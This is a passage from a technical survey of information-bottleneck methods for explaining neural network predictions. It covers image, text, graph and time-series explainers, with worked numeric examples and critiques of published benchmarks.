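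Deep layers give blurry maps because they have few spatial positions. Early layers give finer maps, but IBA's estimate of the information is worse there because it treats units as independent, while neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. For example, consider an 8 × 8 patch of sky in which every pixel has the same shade. With λ = 0.5 and separate noise on each pixel, the 64 noisy copies contain 3 bits of information about the shade, but IBA's formula gives 41. Because of this overestimate, the optimiser replaces too much of the image with noise, including the broom.

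Noise on raw pixels also produces speckled images unlike any the classifier trained on, so a change in its output may be due to the speckle. In text networks and vision transformers, a deep layer may mix the positions so thoroughly that a position no longer represents one word or patch.

### Noise on pixels, guided by a deep layer

InputIBA, the method that *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* introduced in 2021, puts the noise on the pixels but takes its idea of what matters from a deep layer. It has three stages:

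1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer, where the bell-curve assumption is reasonable.
2. Look for a mask g on the pixels that has the same effect. A generator network proposes noisy images, which run through the classifier up to the deep layer. A second network tries to tell the results from those of stage 1, and the generator trains until the two distributions are close.
3. Fit the final pixel mask λ. The compression term now compares the noisy pixels with the distribution from stage 2, not with pure noise.

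For a pixel with value x, mean μ and variance σ², the price in nats becomes

ln( (1 − gλ)/(1 − λ) ) + ½ [ (1 − λ)² + λ²(1 − g)²(x − μ)²/σ² ] / (1 − gλ)² − ½

When g = 0, this is IBA's original penalty, and when g = 1, it is zero. The table shows the penalty for letting a pixel through with little noise (λ = 0.9) when its value is one standard deviation from the mean.

| Pixel's value of g from stage 2 | Price in bits |
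|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 |

Keeping a pixel that the deep layer needed therefore adds little to the penalty, while keeping any other pixel adds the full amount. This protects the broom, but it also passes on the deep layer's omissions. If the fit in stage 1 dropped one of two redundant monkeys, keeping that monkey's pixels in stage 3 would add a large penalty. The penalty now measures only what the noisy pixels reveal about the photograph beyond the stage 2 mask, so a fully revealed pixel can add nothing to it. It is therefore not comparable with IBA's bits.

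The experiments on VGG-16 used 10 fitting steps at the deep layer, 20 epochs of generator training and 60 steps on the pixels, which took 24 seconds per photograph. The localisation score is the share of each heatmap's strongest signal that falls inside a box around the object, averaged over many thresholds. On 1,000 photographs, InputIBA scored 0.476, guided backpropagation 0.421, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. InputIBA also did best when pixels were added or removed in order of importance. When the classifier was retrained on damaged images instead, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, but smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap.

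Putting the noise on the input helped most clearly with text. On a recurrent network that labels film reviews, IBA at a hidden layer gave high scores to all the words of an example review. Each hidden state summarises the words before it, so its score isn't a score for the word at that position. InputIBA, which puts the noise on the input words, picked out the relevant ones.

### Noise on pixels, priced by a denoiser

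Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution* (2025), avoid the bell-curve assumption about pixels altogether. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to measure the information. Each pixel gets its own noise level:

z = √s · x + √(1 − s) · ε, where s = sigmoid(α)

The number α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The two weights are square roots whose squares sum to 1, so a pixel with the same variance as the noise keeps that variance at every noise level. IBA's mixture halves that variance at λ = 0.5.

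Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005) proved that the mutual information between x and z grows with the SNR at a rate equal to half the mean squared error of the best possible denoiser. Integrating this rate from an SNR of zero to the actual SNR gives the mutual information in nats. When the denoiser can already guess the pixel, reducing the noise adds little information.

For a single Gaussian pixel with variance 1, the lowest possible error is 1/(1 + SNR) and the total is ½ ln(1 + SNR) nats, which is 0.5 bits at an SNR of 1 and 1 bit at an SNR of 3. IBA at λ = 0.5 also has an SNR of 1, but its bound there is 0.64 bits. A denoiser helps more when pixels resemble one another. It can average the 64 pixels of sky, which lowers its error and reduces the count to the correct 3 bits.

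The method doesn't use this count while it fits the mask, because that would be slow. Instead, a U-Net, a type of network that maps an image to an image, predicts α for every pixel, and the training loss is the classification loss plus β times the average of α. Chen, Li and colleagues justify this by proving that a lower SNR always means less information. But information doesn't fall at a constant rate as α falls. For the bell-curve pixel, lowering α from 5 to 4 removes 0.71 bits, while lowering it from −5 to −6 removes 0.003 bits, yet both reduce the penalty by the same amount. The optimiser therefore keeps lowering the loss by adding noise to pixels that already carry almost no information. The method calculates the bits only afterwards, by training a second U-Net to remove noise and integrating its error to get the heatmap.

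The published procedure for computing the bits has two problems. The derivation starts the integral at an SNR of 0, but the heatmap formula starts it at α = 0, which is an SNR of 1. This leaves out half a bit for a pixel with a Gaussian distribution and gives negative scores to noisier pixels. The algorithm also lists a single image as the denoiser's training data. A denoiser that memorised that image could remove any noise from it perfectly, and the integral would be zero. This second problem disappears if the single image is shorthand for a whole data set.

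The main test starts with an image of pure noise and restores the original pixel values in order of importance until the classifier reaches 90% confidence. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, the diffusion method needed 2.5% of the values, InputIBA 13.2%, IBA 16.5% and integrated gradients 99.5%. The lead is large, but the diffusion method fits its mask by putting noise on pixels while keeping the classifier's confidence high, which is almost what the test measures. The result shows that VGG-16 can reach 90% confidence from about 3,800 pixel values on a noisy background, an input very different from a photograph.

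The three bottleneck methods differed less on other tests. For each, 99.7% to 99.8% of the most important values fell inside the box around the object. On images with exact outlines of the objects, the share inside the outline was 51.1% for the diffusion method, 48.8% for IBA and 46.8% for InputIBA. With each method, about half of the values needed for the prediction were therefore outside the object.

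### Noise between the layers of a text model

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token (a word or part of a word). At every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between the tokens. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* applied IBA to BERT, Google's 2018 transformer with 12 layers. The method adds noise to all the vectors after one layer, fits the mask to a single text, and scores each token by adding up the information in its vector.

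The experiments added the noise after layer 9. The table shows how far the probability of the target class fell when the 11% of tokens with the highest scores were removed from the original model's input. A larger fall suggests that the method found tokens that mattered to the model's prediction.

| Task | Bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
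| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| The same with unfamiliar kinds of text (MNLI, mismatched) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| The same question on a smaller data set (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

The bottleneck was best on every task except news topics, where none of the three methods changed the probability much. A news article probably has many words that reveal its topic, so removing 11% of them changes little.

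The choice of layer mattered a lot. On 1,000 film reviews, noise after layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores. At layer 1 the vectors have hardly mixed, so the scores probably reflect the sentiment of individual words. The result for layers 8 and 9 fits a finding by Xin and colleagues (2020) that BERT does not do much worse when stopped there than when run to the end. The penalty β also mattered, and when it was a millionth or less, the scores were about as good as those from using the size of the layer's own values.

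By layer 9, attention has mixed the tokens eight or nine times. A high score for the position of "liked" means that the vector there matters, but that vector also contains information from the rest of the review. In one example the highest scores went to "liked" and "intrigued" at most layers, which suggests that the vectors still largely represent their own words. In another, BERT had to recognise a contradiction between two sentences, and "never" stood out only from layer 7 onwards. A map from a single layer can't show whether the evidence enters the decision that late or whether the vector by then contained evidence from other words.

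### Noise on one half of an image-text pair

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, turns an image and a text into two vectors in the same space, where similar vectors mean a good match. It has no fixed list of classes, so a bottleneck that explains a match needs something other than a class label as Y. M2IB, the method in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), uses the other half of the pair. It adds noise to the image representation and keeps what is needed to match the text, or does the same with the two swapped. The heatmap for a photograph therefore changes with the caption.

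M2IB works with any model that puts all its kinds of data into one shared space. The paper's experiments use one version of CLIP. It also applies the method to ImageBind, which covers six kinds of data, but shows only example heatmaps for that model. M2IB's main weakness, mentioned earlier, is that its scores depend heavily on β. This may be partly because the similarity of two vectors isn't measured in bits, so there is no obvious way to weigh it against the information in the mask.

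### One mask for many layers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, usually 196, and treats them as tokens. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran IBA at different layers of such models and got different explanations of the same decision. In one image, IBA highlighted a barrel at the second layer, the top of some wheels at the fifth and the bottom of the wheels at the eighth. Heatmaps differed more when the layers were further apart. No single layer was best for most images, so a user can't choose one in advance.

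Hong and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of running IBA at every layer and combining the maps. This improved the explanations only for images that the model was confident about, and it multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

CoIBA adds noise to many layers at once and fits a single mask for all of them. Each layer works on the noisy output of the one before. The mask has one number λ per patch, which applies to all of the patch's units at every noisy layer. For a medium-sized vision transformer, CoIBA fits 196 numbers, while IBA fits 150,528. A patch with λ = 0 is replaced by noise in every targeted layer, so if the model still predicts the label, the prediction didn't depend on the patch's real values at any of those layers.

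Each noisy layer should have its own compression term and its own β. To avoid tuning them all, Hong and colleagues penalise only the information that passes through the first noisy layer. They state that this amount is at least as large as the average information that passes from one noisy layer to the next, because repeated noise can only reduce the information.

That step isn't proved, and it can fail, because noise from one layer counts as signal at the next. Suppose two units are near-copies of each other, and the next layer computes their difference, which is normally tiny. At λ = 0.5, about 0.8 bits get through the first noise. But the separate noise on the two units makes their difference much larger than usual, and the next layer passes on 2.8 bits about it, nearly all of which describe the noise. For a simple chain of layers, the data-processing inequality does guarantee that later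 layers can't contain more information about the original patches than the first noisy layer let through, which is more useful for an explanation.

A vision transformer isn't quite a simple chain, however. According to their supplement, Hong and colleagues add the noise at the normalisation step before each attention operation. In a standard vision transformer, a skip connection carries the patch's unaltered values around that step to later layers. A patch hidden from one attention operation is therefore still available to the next, which is probably a good reason to add noise to many layers. The skip connection also means that the penalty on the first noisy layer doesn't strictly limit what reaches the others.

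Hong and colleagues compared CoIBA with six methods on ten models, using 6,000 ImageNet photographs. They added or removed pixels in order of importance and measured the classifier's confidence in the class. CoIBA had the best scores on every model. On the medium-sized vision transformer, CoIBA scored 62.58 for adding pixels and IBA scored 59.06 (higher is better). For removing pixels, CoIBA scored 13.01 and IBA scored 17.23 (lower is better). CoIBA took 0.062 seconds per image and IBA took 0.060.

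CoIBA's leads partly reflect tuning. The supplement compares several choices of layers on the same kind of test and keeps those that broadly did best, which were layers 4 to 12 in medium-sized models and 8 to 24 in large ones. IBA used only the sixth layer. IBA's heatmaps also matched the boxes around objects better on the medium-sized vision transformer, scoring 0.297 to CoIBA's 0.248, though CoIBA did better on most of the other models.

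FunnyBirds gives a clearer picture of what the extra layers add, because its artificial birds are built from known parts and the right explanation follows from the design. IBA was slightly better at finding all the important parts (96.0 against 93.5), but CoIBA was far better at recognising which parts belong to which class (98.2 against 71.7). Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues had found the same weakness in IBA, whose heatmaps differed between classes only when the noise was added at the final layer. CoIBA's noise extends to the last layers, where the model separates the classes.

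The penalty β also needs care here. With β = 1, the model with noise still gave the right label for 98.8% of the photographs it normally gets right, but also for 88.8% of those it normally gets wrong, which is the label leakage that fitted IBA masks showed on ResNet-50. With β = 10, the two figures fell to 15.2% and 13.4%. Hong and colleagues recommend β = 1, but their supplement lists it as 10, and anyone who copied that value would get heatmaps of a model that no longer works.

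### Training the classifier to be easier to explain

All these methods leave the classifier unchanged. S-IB, the method in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025), changes the classifier during training so that ordinary attribution methods later produce cleaner maps. It adds no noise.

At each training step, the method calculates how sensitive the classifier's confidence is to each pixel. A fixed formula turns the most sensitive regions into a soft foreground mask. One extra loss term encourages similar images to have similar foreground sensitivities, and another penalises variation in the sensitivity to the background. Training requires only class labels. Neither term is a mutual information, and Shu describes the method as an optimisation bias, not an information bottleneck in the classical sense.

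With S-IB, accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of five data sets and four networks, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points. Some combinations had only a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Grad-CAM and two similar methods overlapped with the objects about one point more, while gradient methods hardly changed. Adding pixels in order of importance restored the classifier's confidence faster in all 12 combinations of four networks and three sets of animal photographs. Removing them gave worse results in 9 of the 12. Training took about 2.4 times as long and needed twice the memory.

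IBA and its successors identify what an existing classifier needed for a prediction, whereas S-IB trains a new classifier, and its heatmaps explain that one. A hospital that wants to know why its current model flagged an X-ray can't find out from a retrained model, because the retraining may have changed the evidence the model relies on. The mixed results for removing pixels also suggest that tidier heatmaps aren't necessarily more faithful. S-IB is useful to someone who has yet to train a model and wants one that concentrates on the object.

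### The methods side by side

| Method | Where the noise goes | Model runs for one explanation | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | one hidden layer | 100 noisy runs | coarse maps; the result depends on the layer |
| InputIBA | input pixels or words, guided by a deep layer | 70 fitting steps and 20 passes of generator training (24 seconds) | slow and complex; inherits the deep layer's omissions |
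| Diffusion bottleneck | input pixels | no fixed number; two U-Nets train until they converge | the penalty only roughly follows the information; inputs look nothing like photographs |
| IBA in BERT | one layer, usually the ninth | a new fit for each text | attention has already mixed the tokens |
| M2IB | the image half or the text half of a pair | a new fit for each pair | very sensitive to β |
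| CoIBA | layers 4–12 or 8–24, with one shared mask | 100 noisy runs (0.06 seconds) | the bound across layers is unproved; fails if β is too high |
| S-IB | none; changes the training | no extra runs, but training takes 2.4 times as long | explains a new model, not the existing one |

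## Text, graphs and time series: when the best-scoring subset is the wrong explanation

The subset with the highest score can still be a bad explanation, because mutual information measures only part of what people want. They may want the words that caused a label rather than words that usually appear beside them, all of the evidence rather than just enough to determine the label, or, in a molecule, a recognisable group of atoms. Maximising I(X_S;Y) doesn't enforce any of these requirements.

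### Rationales in text

In language processing, a "rationale" is a short passage that is enough for a prediction. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the standard method for extracting rationales. Like L2X, their method trains a selector and a predictor together to raise the lower bound on I(X_S;Y). Language researchers call this objective the maximum-mutual-information (MMI) criterion.

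L2X explains the output of an existing model, while the method of Lei and colleagues is itself a classifier that predicts the true label. Its predictor receives only the words the selector keeps, but the selector processes the whole text and can still encode the answer in its choice of words.

Maximising mutual information alone would keep the whole text, so these methods add penalties. In the version Chang and colleagues proposed in 2020, one penalty grows with the gap between the share of words kept and a target share. The other grows with the number of switches between kept and dropped words, which favours unbroken passages.

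Paranjape and colleagues (2020) derived the length limit from the information bottleneck instead. Their selector gives each sentence a keep probability p, and the user sets a target r for the share of sentences to keep. The penalty for a sentence is the KL divergence of a coin with probability p from a coin with probability r. The sum over sentences is an upper bound on the information that the mask carries about the text. A sentence with p = r costs nothing, while a firm decision costs some bits:

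| Target r | Cost of certainly keeping (bits) | Cost of certainly dropping (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 |

At r = 0.2, keeping a sentence adds 2 bits more to the penalty than dropping it. Once the selector's decisions are firm, the target length therefore sets a fixed extra penalty for each sentence kept. At r = 0.5, keeping and dropping a sentence add the same amount, so the penalty no longer favours short rationales. Methods for graphs and time series use the same formula with higher targets, for reasons that have little to do with length.

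On a benchmark with human-marked rationales, Paranjape and colleagues' method predicted labels more accurately and agreed more closely with the human rationales than methods that only penalise the size of the mask. When they also trained it on human rationales for a quarter of the examples, it did about as well as a model that read the full text.

### A word that only accompanies the label

Researchers usually test rationales on beer reviews, because each review covers several aspects of a beer and has a separate rating for each. Suppose the label is for appearance. Each review comments on colour, foam and clarity, and each comment is independently favourable half the time. The label is positive when at least two of the three are favourable. The review also comments on taste, and that comment agrees with the label in nine reviews out of ten, because good breweries tend to get both look and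 taste right.

If the selector must show the same kinds of remark for every review, one remark about the look provides 0.189 bits about the label, two provide 0.5 bits, and the taste remark alone provides 0.531 bits. With a limit of one or two remarks, the best choice under MMI therefore includes taste, although taste played no part in determining the label. The three remarks about the look together provide the full bit, so they become the best choice once the limit allows all three.

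The predictor does use the taste remark, so this case differs from one where the model does not use the feature at all. The explanation is faithful to the predictor, but the predictor has learned the wrong thing. A better optimiser would not help, because the wrong subset scores higher.

### Comparing groups of reviews

Chang and colleagues' response, invariant rationalisation, relies on the cause of a label having a more stable relationship with it than features that merely correlate with it. They divide the data into groups, called environments, and look for a rationale from which a single predictor does as well as one that also receives the group as input. Training penalises the selector for any gap between the two predictors' performance.

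Suppose the taste remark agrees with the label in 95% of craft beer reviews and 85% of supermarket beer reviews, and the groups are equally large. A predictor given only the taste remark has an average code length of 0.469 bits. Adding the group as an input lowers the average to 0.448 bits, a gap of 0.021 bits. For a remark about the look, the gap is zero because the look determines the label in the same way in both groups.

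Taste scores 0.342 bits higher than a single remark about the look, so the penalty needs a weight above 16 to reverse the order. That weight also multiplies estimation errors, so with a weight of 20, an error of 0.01 bits in estimating a gap changes the total by 0.2 bits. This is more than the 0.189 bits that separate a remark about the look from an irrelevant one.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, make a similar argument about penalties in general. If the weight is too small, the selector still tends to pick misleading words, and if the weight is too large, the penalty outweighs the difference between real evidence and noise. They also point out that dividing the data into useful groups requires knowing which companions to worry about.

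Their comparison with invariant rationalisation is weak evidence, however. Invariant rationalisation scores below plain MMI in all nine beer settings with one type of network, but they copied its scores from another paper. With BERT, where they copied the scores of both methods, it does better than MMI on both data sets.

### Scoring what is left over

Wei Liu's group has also proposed criteria based on the words the selector leaves out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, rely on the fact that once the true causes of a label are known, the rest of the text adds no information about it. They therefore minimise the dependence, measured by KL divergence, between the unselected words and the label given the selected words.

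With exact probabilities and a fixed subset length, minimizing the average KL divergence of P(Y|X) from P(Y|x_S) selects the same subset as MMI. This average equals I(X;Y) − I(X_S;Y), and I(X;Y) does not depend on the selection. Any gain in practice therefore has to come from how the networks train.

The 2024 paper instead removes the selected words and measures how much the prediction changes. It maximises KL( P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X_rest) ), where X_rest is the text without the selection, and calls this criterion the maximum remaining discrepancy, or MRD. Removing a remark about taste doesn't change the prediction if the remarks about the look remain, so it scores zero, as does an irrelevant remark about the price. The method doesn't require any division into groups.

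Averaged over reviews, MRD is the information that the selected words add when all the other words are already known. Panda and colleagues used the same quantity to measure causal strength. The criterion replaces one mutual information with another, and the beer example shows where the two differ.

| Remarks selected | MMI score (bits) | MRD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| price | 0 | 0 |
| taste | 0.531 | 0 |
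| one about the look | 0.189 | 0.234 |
| two about the look | 0.500 | 0.399 |
| taste and one about the look | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| all three about the look | 1.000 | 0.469 |
| taste and two about the look | 0.766 | 0.811 |

With one remark about the look, MRD picks correctly and MMI does not, but with three, MMI picks correctly and MRD includes taste. This happens because taste stops being equivalent to noise once part of the real evidence is gone. A reader who has lost two of the remarks about the look can fall back on taste, so removing taste as well does more damage. Liu and colleagues prove that misleading words and noise score the same, but only for selections that consist entirely of one kind of word, so their proof does not cover mixed selections.

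MRD still worked well in their experiments. They compared the words each method selected with words that people had marked, using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that were marked with the share of marked words that were selected. On six sets of beer and hotel reviews, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the words kept, MRD scored higher than plain MMI in all 18 settings and highest of any method in 17. Its largest lead over their own 2023 criterion, the strongest rival overall, was an F1 score of 63.5 against 53.1.

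### Diminishing returns

A rationale can also be incomplete without containing anything misleading. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much a predictor gains from each additional part of the true rationale. They took the passages that people had marked in reviews of a beer's aroma, replaced a share of the words with random words from elsewhere in the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. As the share of true words grew, accuracy rose and the loss fell, but both changed more slowly past about 60%.

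The first of their two reasons is that the function that turns the predictor's internal score into a probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose each of three favourable phrases adds 2 to the log-odds of a positive label. The loss is 1 bit with no phrases, 0.18 bits with one, 0.03 with two and 0.004 with three. The first phrase therefore lowers the loss by 0.82 bits and the third by only 0.02.

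The other reason is redundancy. Once "superb" is known, for example, "wonderful" adds little. Redundancy is common but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, not universal. In the beer example, the three remarks about the look add 0.189, 0.311 and 0.5 bits in turn, so each adds more than the one before.

Whether diminishing returns make the objective wrong depends on how it limits length. If the method subtracts 0.1 bits from the score for each phrase, the best-scoring subset leaves out the third phrase, however good the optimiser is. If the method fixes the length at three phrases, the complete rationale scores best, but only 0.02 bits higher than two good phrases and some filler, so the gradient towards it is tiny.

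Stopping early suits a reader who wants the shortest passage that is enough to predict the label, but not one who needs all of the evidence, such as a doctor reading the chest X-rays used to test Inverse IBA.

### Maximising the norm

Liu and colleagues' replacement, N2R ("norm to rationale"), trains the predictor in the usual way but changes what the selector aims for. The predictor's encoder turns the kept words into a vector, and the selector minimises

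−log ‖Enc(x_S)‖

Here ‖Enc(x_S)‖ is the norm, or length, of that vector. The idea comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained layer responds strongly to a limited set of directions in its input space. Two random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular, so an input unrelated to those directions produces an output close to zero. Familiar inputs line up with the learned directions and produce long vectors.

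If useful information is spread evenly over the dimensions of the input, the norm grows in proportion to the share of true words. Liu and colleagues say this assumption may not hold, but in their test on aroma reviews the norm grew even faster as the rationale neared completion. It grew slowly at the start, when the prediction loss was falling quickly, so they also tried adding the two objectives together. The table shows F1 scores with about 15% of the words kept. A2I is the best rival method in their comparison, and the last row is for a language model they fine-tuned on the labels and asked for its rationale.

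| Method | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Hotel, service | Hotel, cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MMI | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| A2I | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R plus MMI | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |

N2R beats MMI on all four sets, but by uneven margins. On aroma it leads A2I by 1.1 points, about the same as the spread between its own runs. The paper claims a 5.1% improvement over A2I on hotel service, but that figure is for the combined method, and N2R alone improves by 3.2%. Among the methods in the table that train a selector, the combination of the norm and MMI scores highest on all four sets, which suggests that the norm is useful as a supplement to mutual information, not a replacement for it. The fine-tuned language model beats the combination only on hotel service.

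The norm has its own weakness, since it does not depend on the label and shows only which words the predictor's encoder responds to. If the predictor has learned to rely on taste, taste words will also produce long vectors, so N2R has no built-in protection against misleading correlations.

A test on telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs gave more encouraging results. In one example, MMI selected a small part of the bird and a lot of the water, while N2R selected the whole bird. Over the data set, N2R's F1 score was 49.1 and MMI's was 35.0. N2R's classification accuracy was 86.5%, slightly above the 85.0% of an ordinary classifier that saw the whole photograph.

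When a language model writes its own rationale, a correct answer is also weak evidence that the reasons given are good. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had large models write step-by-step checks of claims from social media and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. They then deleted one step at a time and measured a smaller model's confidence in that verdict. For about 43% of the steps, confidence rose after the deletion. Deleting single steps undervalues repeated evidence, since either of two similar steps can replace the other, but that would explain confidence staying about the same, not rising.

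### GNNExplainer

A graph neural network reads data made of nodes and edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so removing an edge closes a route for information. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for the small subgraph G_S that matters most for one prediction. Its objective is

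maximise H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S), with a limit on the number of edges in G_S

The trained network fixes H(Y), so the task is to find the subgraph that gives the network's output the lowest entropy. A graph with 100 edges has about 10^30 subsets of edges, which is far too many to try. Ying and colleagues get to a problem that gradient descent can solve in four steps:

1. Treat the subgraph as random, with an independent keep probability for each edge, and minimise the average entropy over random subgraphs.
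2. Replace the average over subgraphs with a single graph whose edges have fractional weights, equal to the keep probabilities. If the entropy is a convex function of the weights, this gives a lower bound on the average.
3. Write each weight as σ(M), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and M is a parameter that gradient descent can change.
4. Add a penalty on the sum of the weights, to keep the subgraph small, and another on the entropy of each weight, to push it towards 0 or 1.

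A lower bound does not limit how high the average can be, and even that bound is not guaranteed to hold, because neural networks are not convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the lack of convexity and justify the step by the quality of the resulting explanations.

The objective is written like a mutual information but isn't one, because the condition G = G_S fixes a single subgraph instead of averaging over all of them. Like the single-input scores in the switch example, it can be negative. It also rewards confident predictions even when they contradict the network's original one. Suppose the network gives a molecule a 90% probability of being toxic. If it gives the same probability when shown only one subgraph, the entropy of its prediction is 0.469 bits. If another subgraph leads it to give a 99% probability that the molecule is harmless, the entropy is 0.081 bits, so the second subgraph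 gets the better score.

To explain why the network predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues offer another version that replaces the entropy with the code length of that class, −log₂ P(y | G_S). The misleading subgraph then scores much worse, at 6.64 bits. But a subgraph that makes the network 99% sure of "toxic" scores better than one that reproduces the original 90%, so the explanation can overstate the network's confidence, as other class-specific methods do.

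GNNExplainer's probabilities also differ from those in the relevance term, which average over everything the missing part of the input could have been. GNNExplainer instead runs the network once on a graph with down-weighted edges, so its result depends on how the network happens to treat such graphs.

### Trivial solutions and unfamiliar graphs

Later methods apply the full bottleneck to graphs by maximising I(G_S;Y) − β I(G;G_S). *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) proves that for a large class of tasks this objective has trivial solutions, which score well but explain nothing.

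For example, suppose half of all molecules are toxic, and each toxic one contains a particular group of atoms at one of eight equally likely places. A selector that marks this group, and marks nothing in harmless molecules, provides the full bit of information about the label. Its selection has an entropy of 2.5 bits, because it also reveals where the group is, so the objective is 1 − 2.5β. Another selector marks the same arbitrary edge in every toxic molecule and nothing in the others. It also provides the full bit, but its selection has an entropy of only 1 bit, so the objective is 1 − β. The second selector therefore scores higher for every β above zero, even though it is useless as an explanation.

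The compression term makes the problem worse here because it penalises information about location, which is what the user wants to know. An explanation is meant to convey some of the input information that the bottleneck is designed to discard.

Scoring the subgraph with the original network instead of a newly trained predictor can rule out the arbitrary edge. The original network never learned that this edge stands for "toxic", so the edge doesn't work as a code. But the network also wasn't trained on molecules with only one bond. Such a fragment is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, and the network's output may reflect the fragment's odd shape and not the chemistry.

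Miao, Liu and Li (2022) propose one of several ways around this trade-off, a stochastic attention method called GSAT. A selector gives each edge a probability p of being kept. The penalty is the KL divergence of p from a target r, as in the work of Paranjape and colleagues, but r is high. With r = 0.7, the selector can leave an unimportant edge at 0.7 with no penalty. Raising an edge to 1 adds a penalty of 0.51 bits, which is worthwhile if the prediction needs that edge. The explanation consists of the edges whose probability stands out from the rest.

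This reverses the ranking in the molecule example. In a graph with 30 edges, marking a group of five edges takes 2.6 bits, while cutting the graph down to one arbitrary edge takes about 51. Most of the graph also stays in place, so the classifier rarely sees a tiny fragment. The selector can still encode the label in its choice of edges, but only weakly. If it always keeps one arbitrary edge in toxic molecules and keeps that edge with probability 0.7 in the others, the edge provides only 0.17 bits of information about the label.

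Miao and colleagues report that, on eight data sets, GSAT improved on earlier methods by up to 20% in identifying the right edges and up to 5% in prediction accuracy. GSAT normally trains its classifier together with the selector, so its explanations describe that classifier rather than one already in use.

MixupExplainer, from Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), keeps the original network and attaches the candidate explanation to the unimportant part of another graph, so the network receives a graph of normal size. Graph size is also a concern when researchers score explanations. The usual fidelity scores delete the explanation, or everything else, and check whether the output changes. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) proposed a corrected version that removes only a random fraction of the edges each time. If an explanation covers 5 of 30 edges, the usual sufficiency test deletes the other 25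 and leaves 5, while a version that removes a random tenth of those 25 leaves 27.5 on average. Small deletions have small effects, however, so the corrected score needs more random draws to be reliable.

Diminishing returns also occur in graphs. Liu and colleagues tested N2R and MMI on BA2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs in which a small planted pattern determines the class. N2R scored 40.2 and MMI 36.4 at selecting the pattern, but the spread between runs was more than 3 points for both. Both methods classified over 95% of the graphs correctly, so getting the class right does not require selecting the pattern accurately.

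### A bottleneck for time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart recording, and each sensor's value at each moment is a feature. Zeroing most of a heart recording leaves a signal that no patient could produce, so unfamiliar inputs are at least as big a problem here as in graphs. *TimeX++* (2024) addresses both this problem and encoding, which it calls the signaling issue. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and also produces counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the classifier's prediction.

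For an attribution, the method has four parts:

1. A selector gives every value a keep probability and draws a hard mask. The penalty is again the KL divergence from a target r, plus a charge for irregular masks, since important events usually last for several moments.
2. The method fills the dropped values with values sampled from the rest of the data, which gives a rough reference series.
3. A generator network turns this into a smoother series. It pays a penalty for straying from the reference and another if its output differs statistically from the reference data.
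4. The original classifier reads the generated series, and the loss is low if it gives its original label.

The classifier doesn't train, so it can't learn a code from the selector. Relevance here means label consistency, not an estimate of mutual information.

At r = 0.5, the default for attributions, the compression penalty does not favour small masks, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the mask's size and randomness. It penalises keeping and dropping a value equally and is lowest when every value has a keep probability of one half, so it favours randomness. The ranking can still be useful, as in GSAT, because it is only worth raising the keep probability above the target for values that the classifier needs.

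The generator creates another loophole because, in the published algorithm, it receives the complete series as well as the mask, so it could restore evidence that the mask dropped. Only the penalty for deviating from the reference prevents this.

### Results on time series

The tests used several artificial data sets in which the important values are known, and heart recordings with marked regions. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means the method ranks all the important values first. Integrated gradients is a widely used gradient method, and TimeX is the predecessor of TimeX++. SeqComb-UV has data from one sensor and SeqComb-MV from several. The last two rows show TimeX++ with one part of its loss removed. Zheng and colleagues tested these versions on three of the data sets.

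| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |
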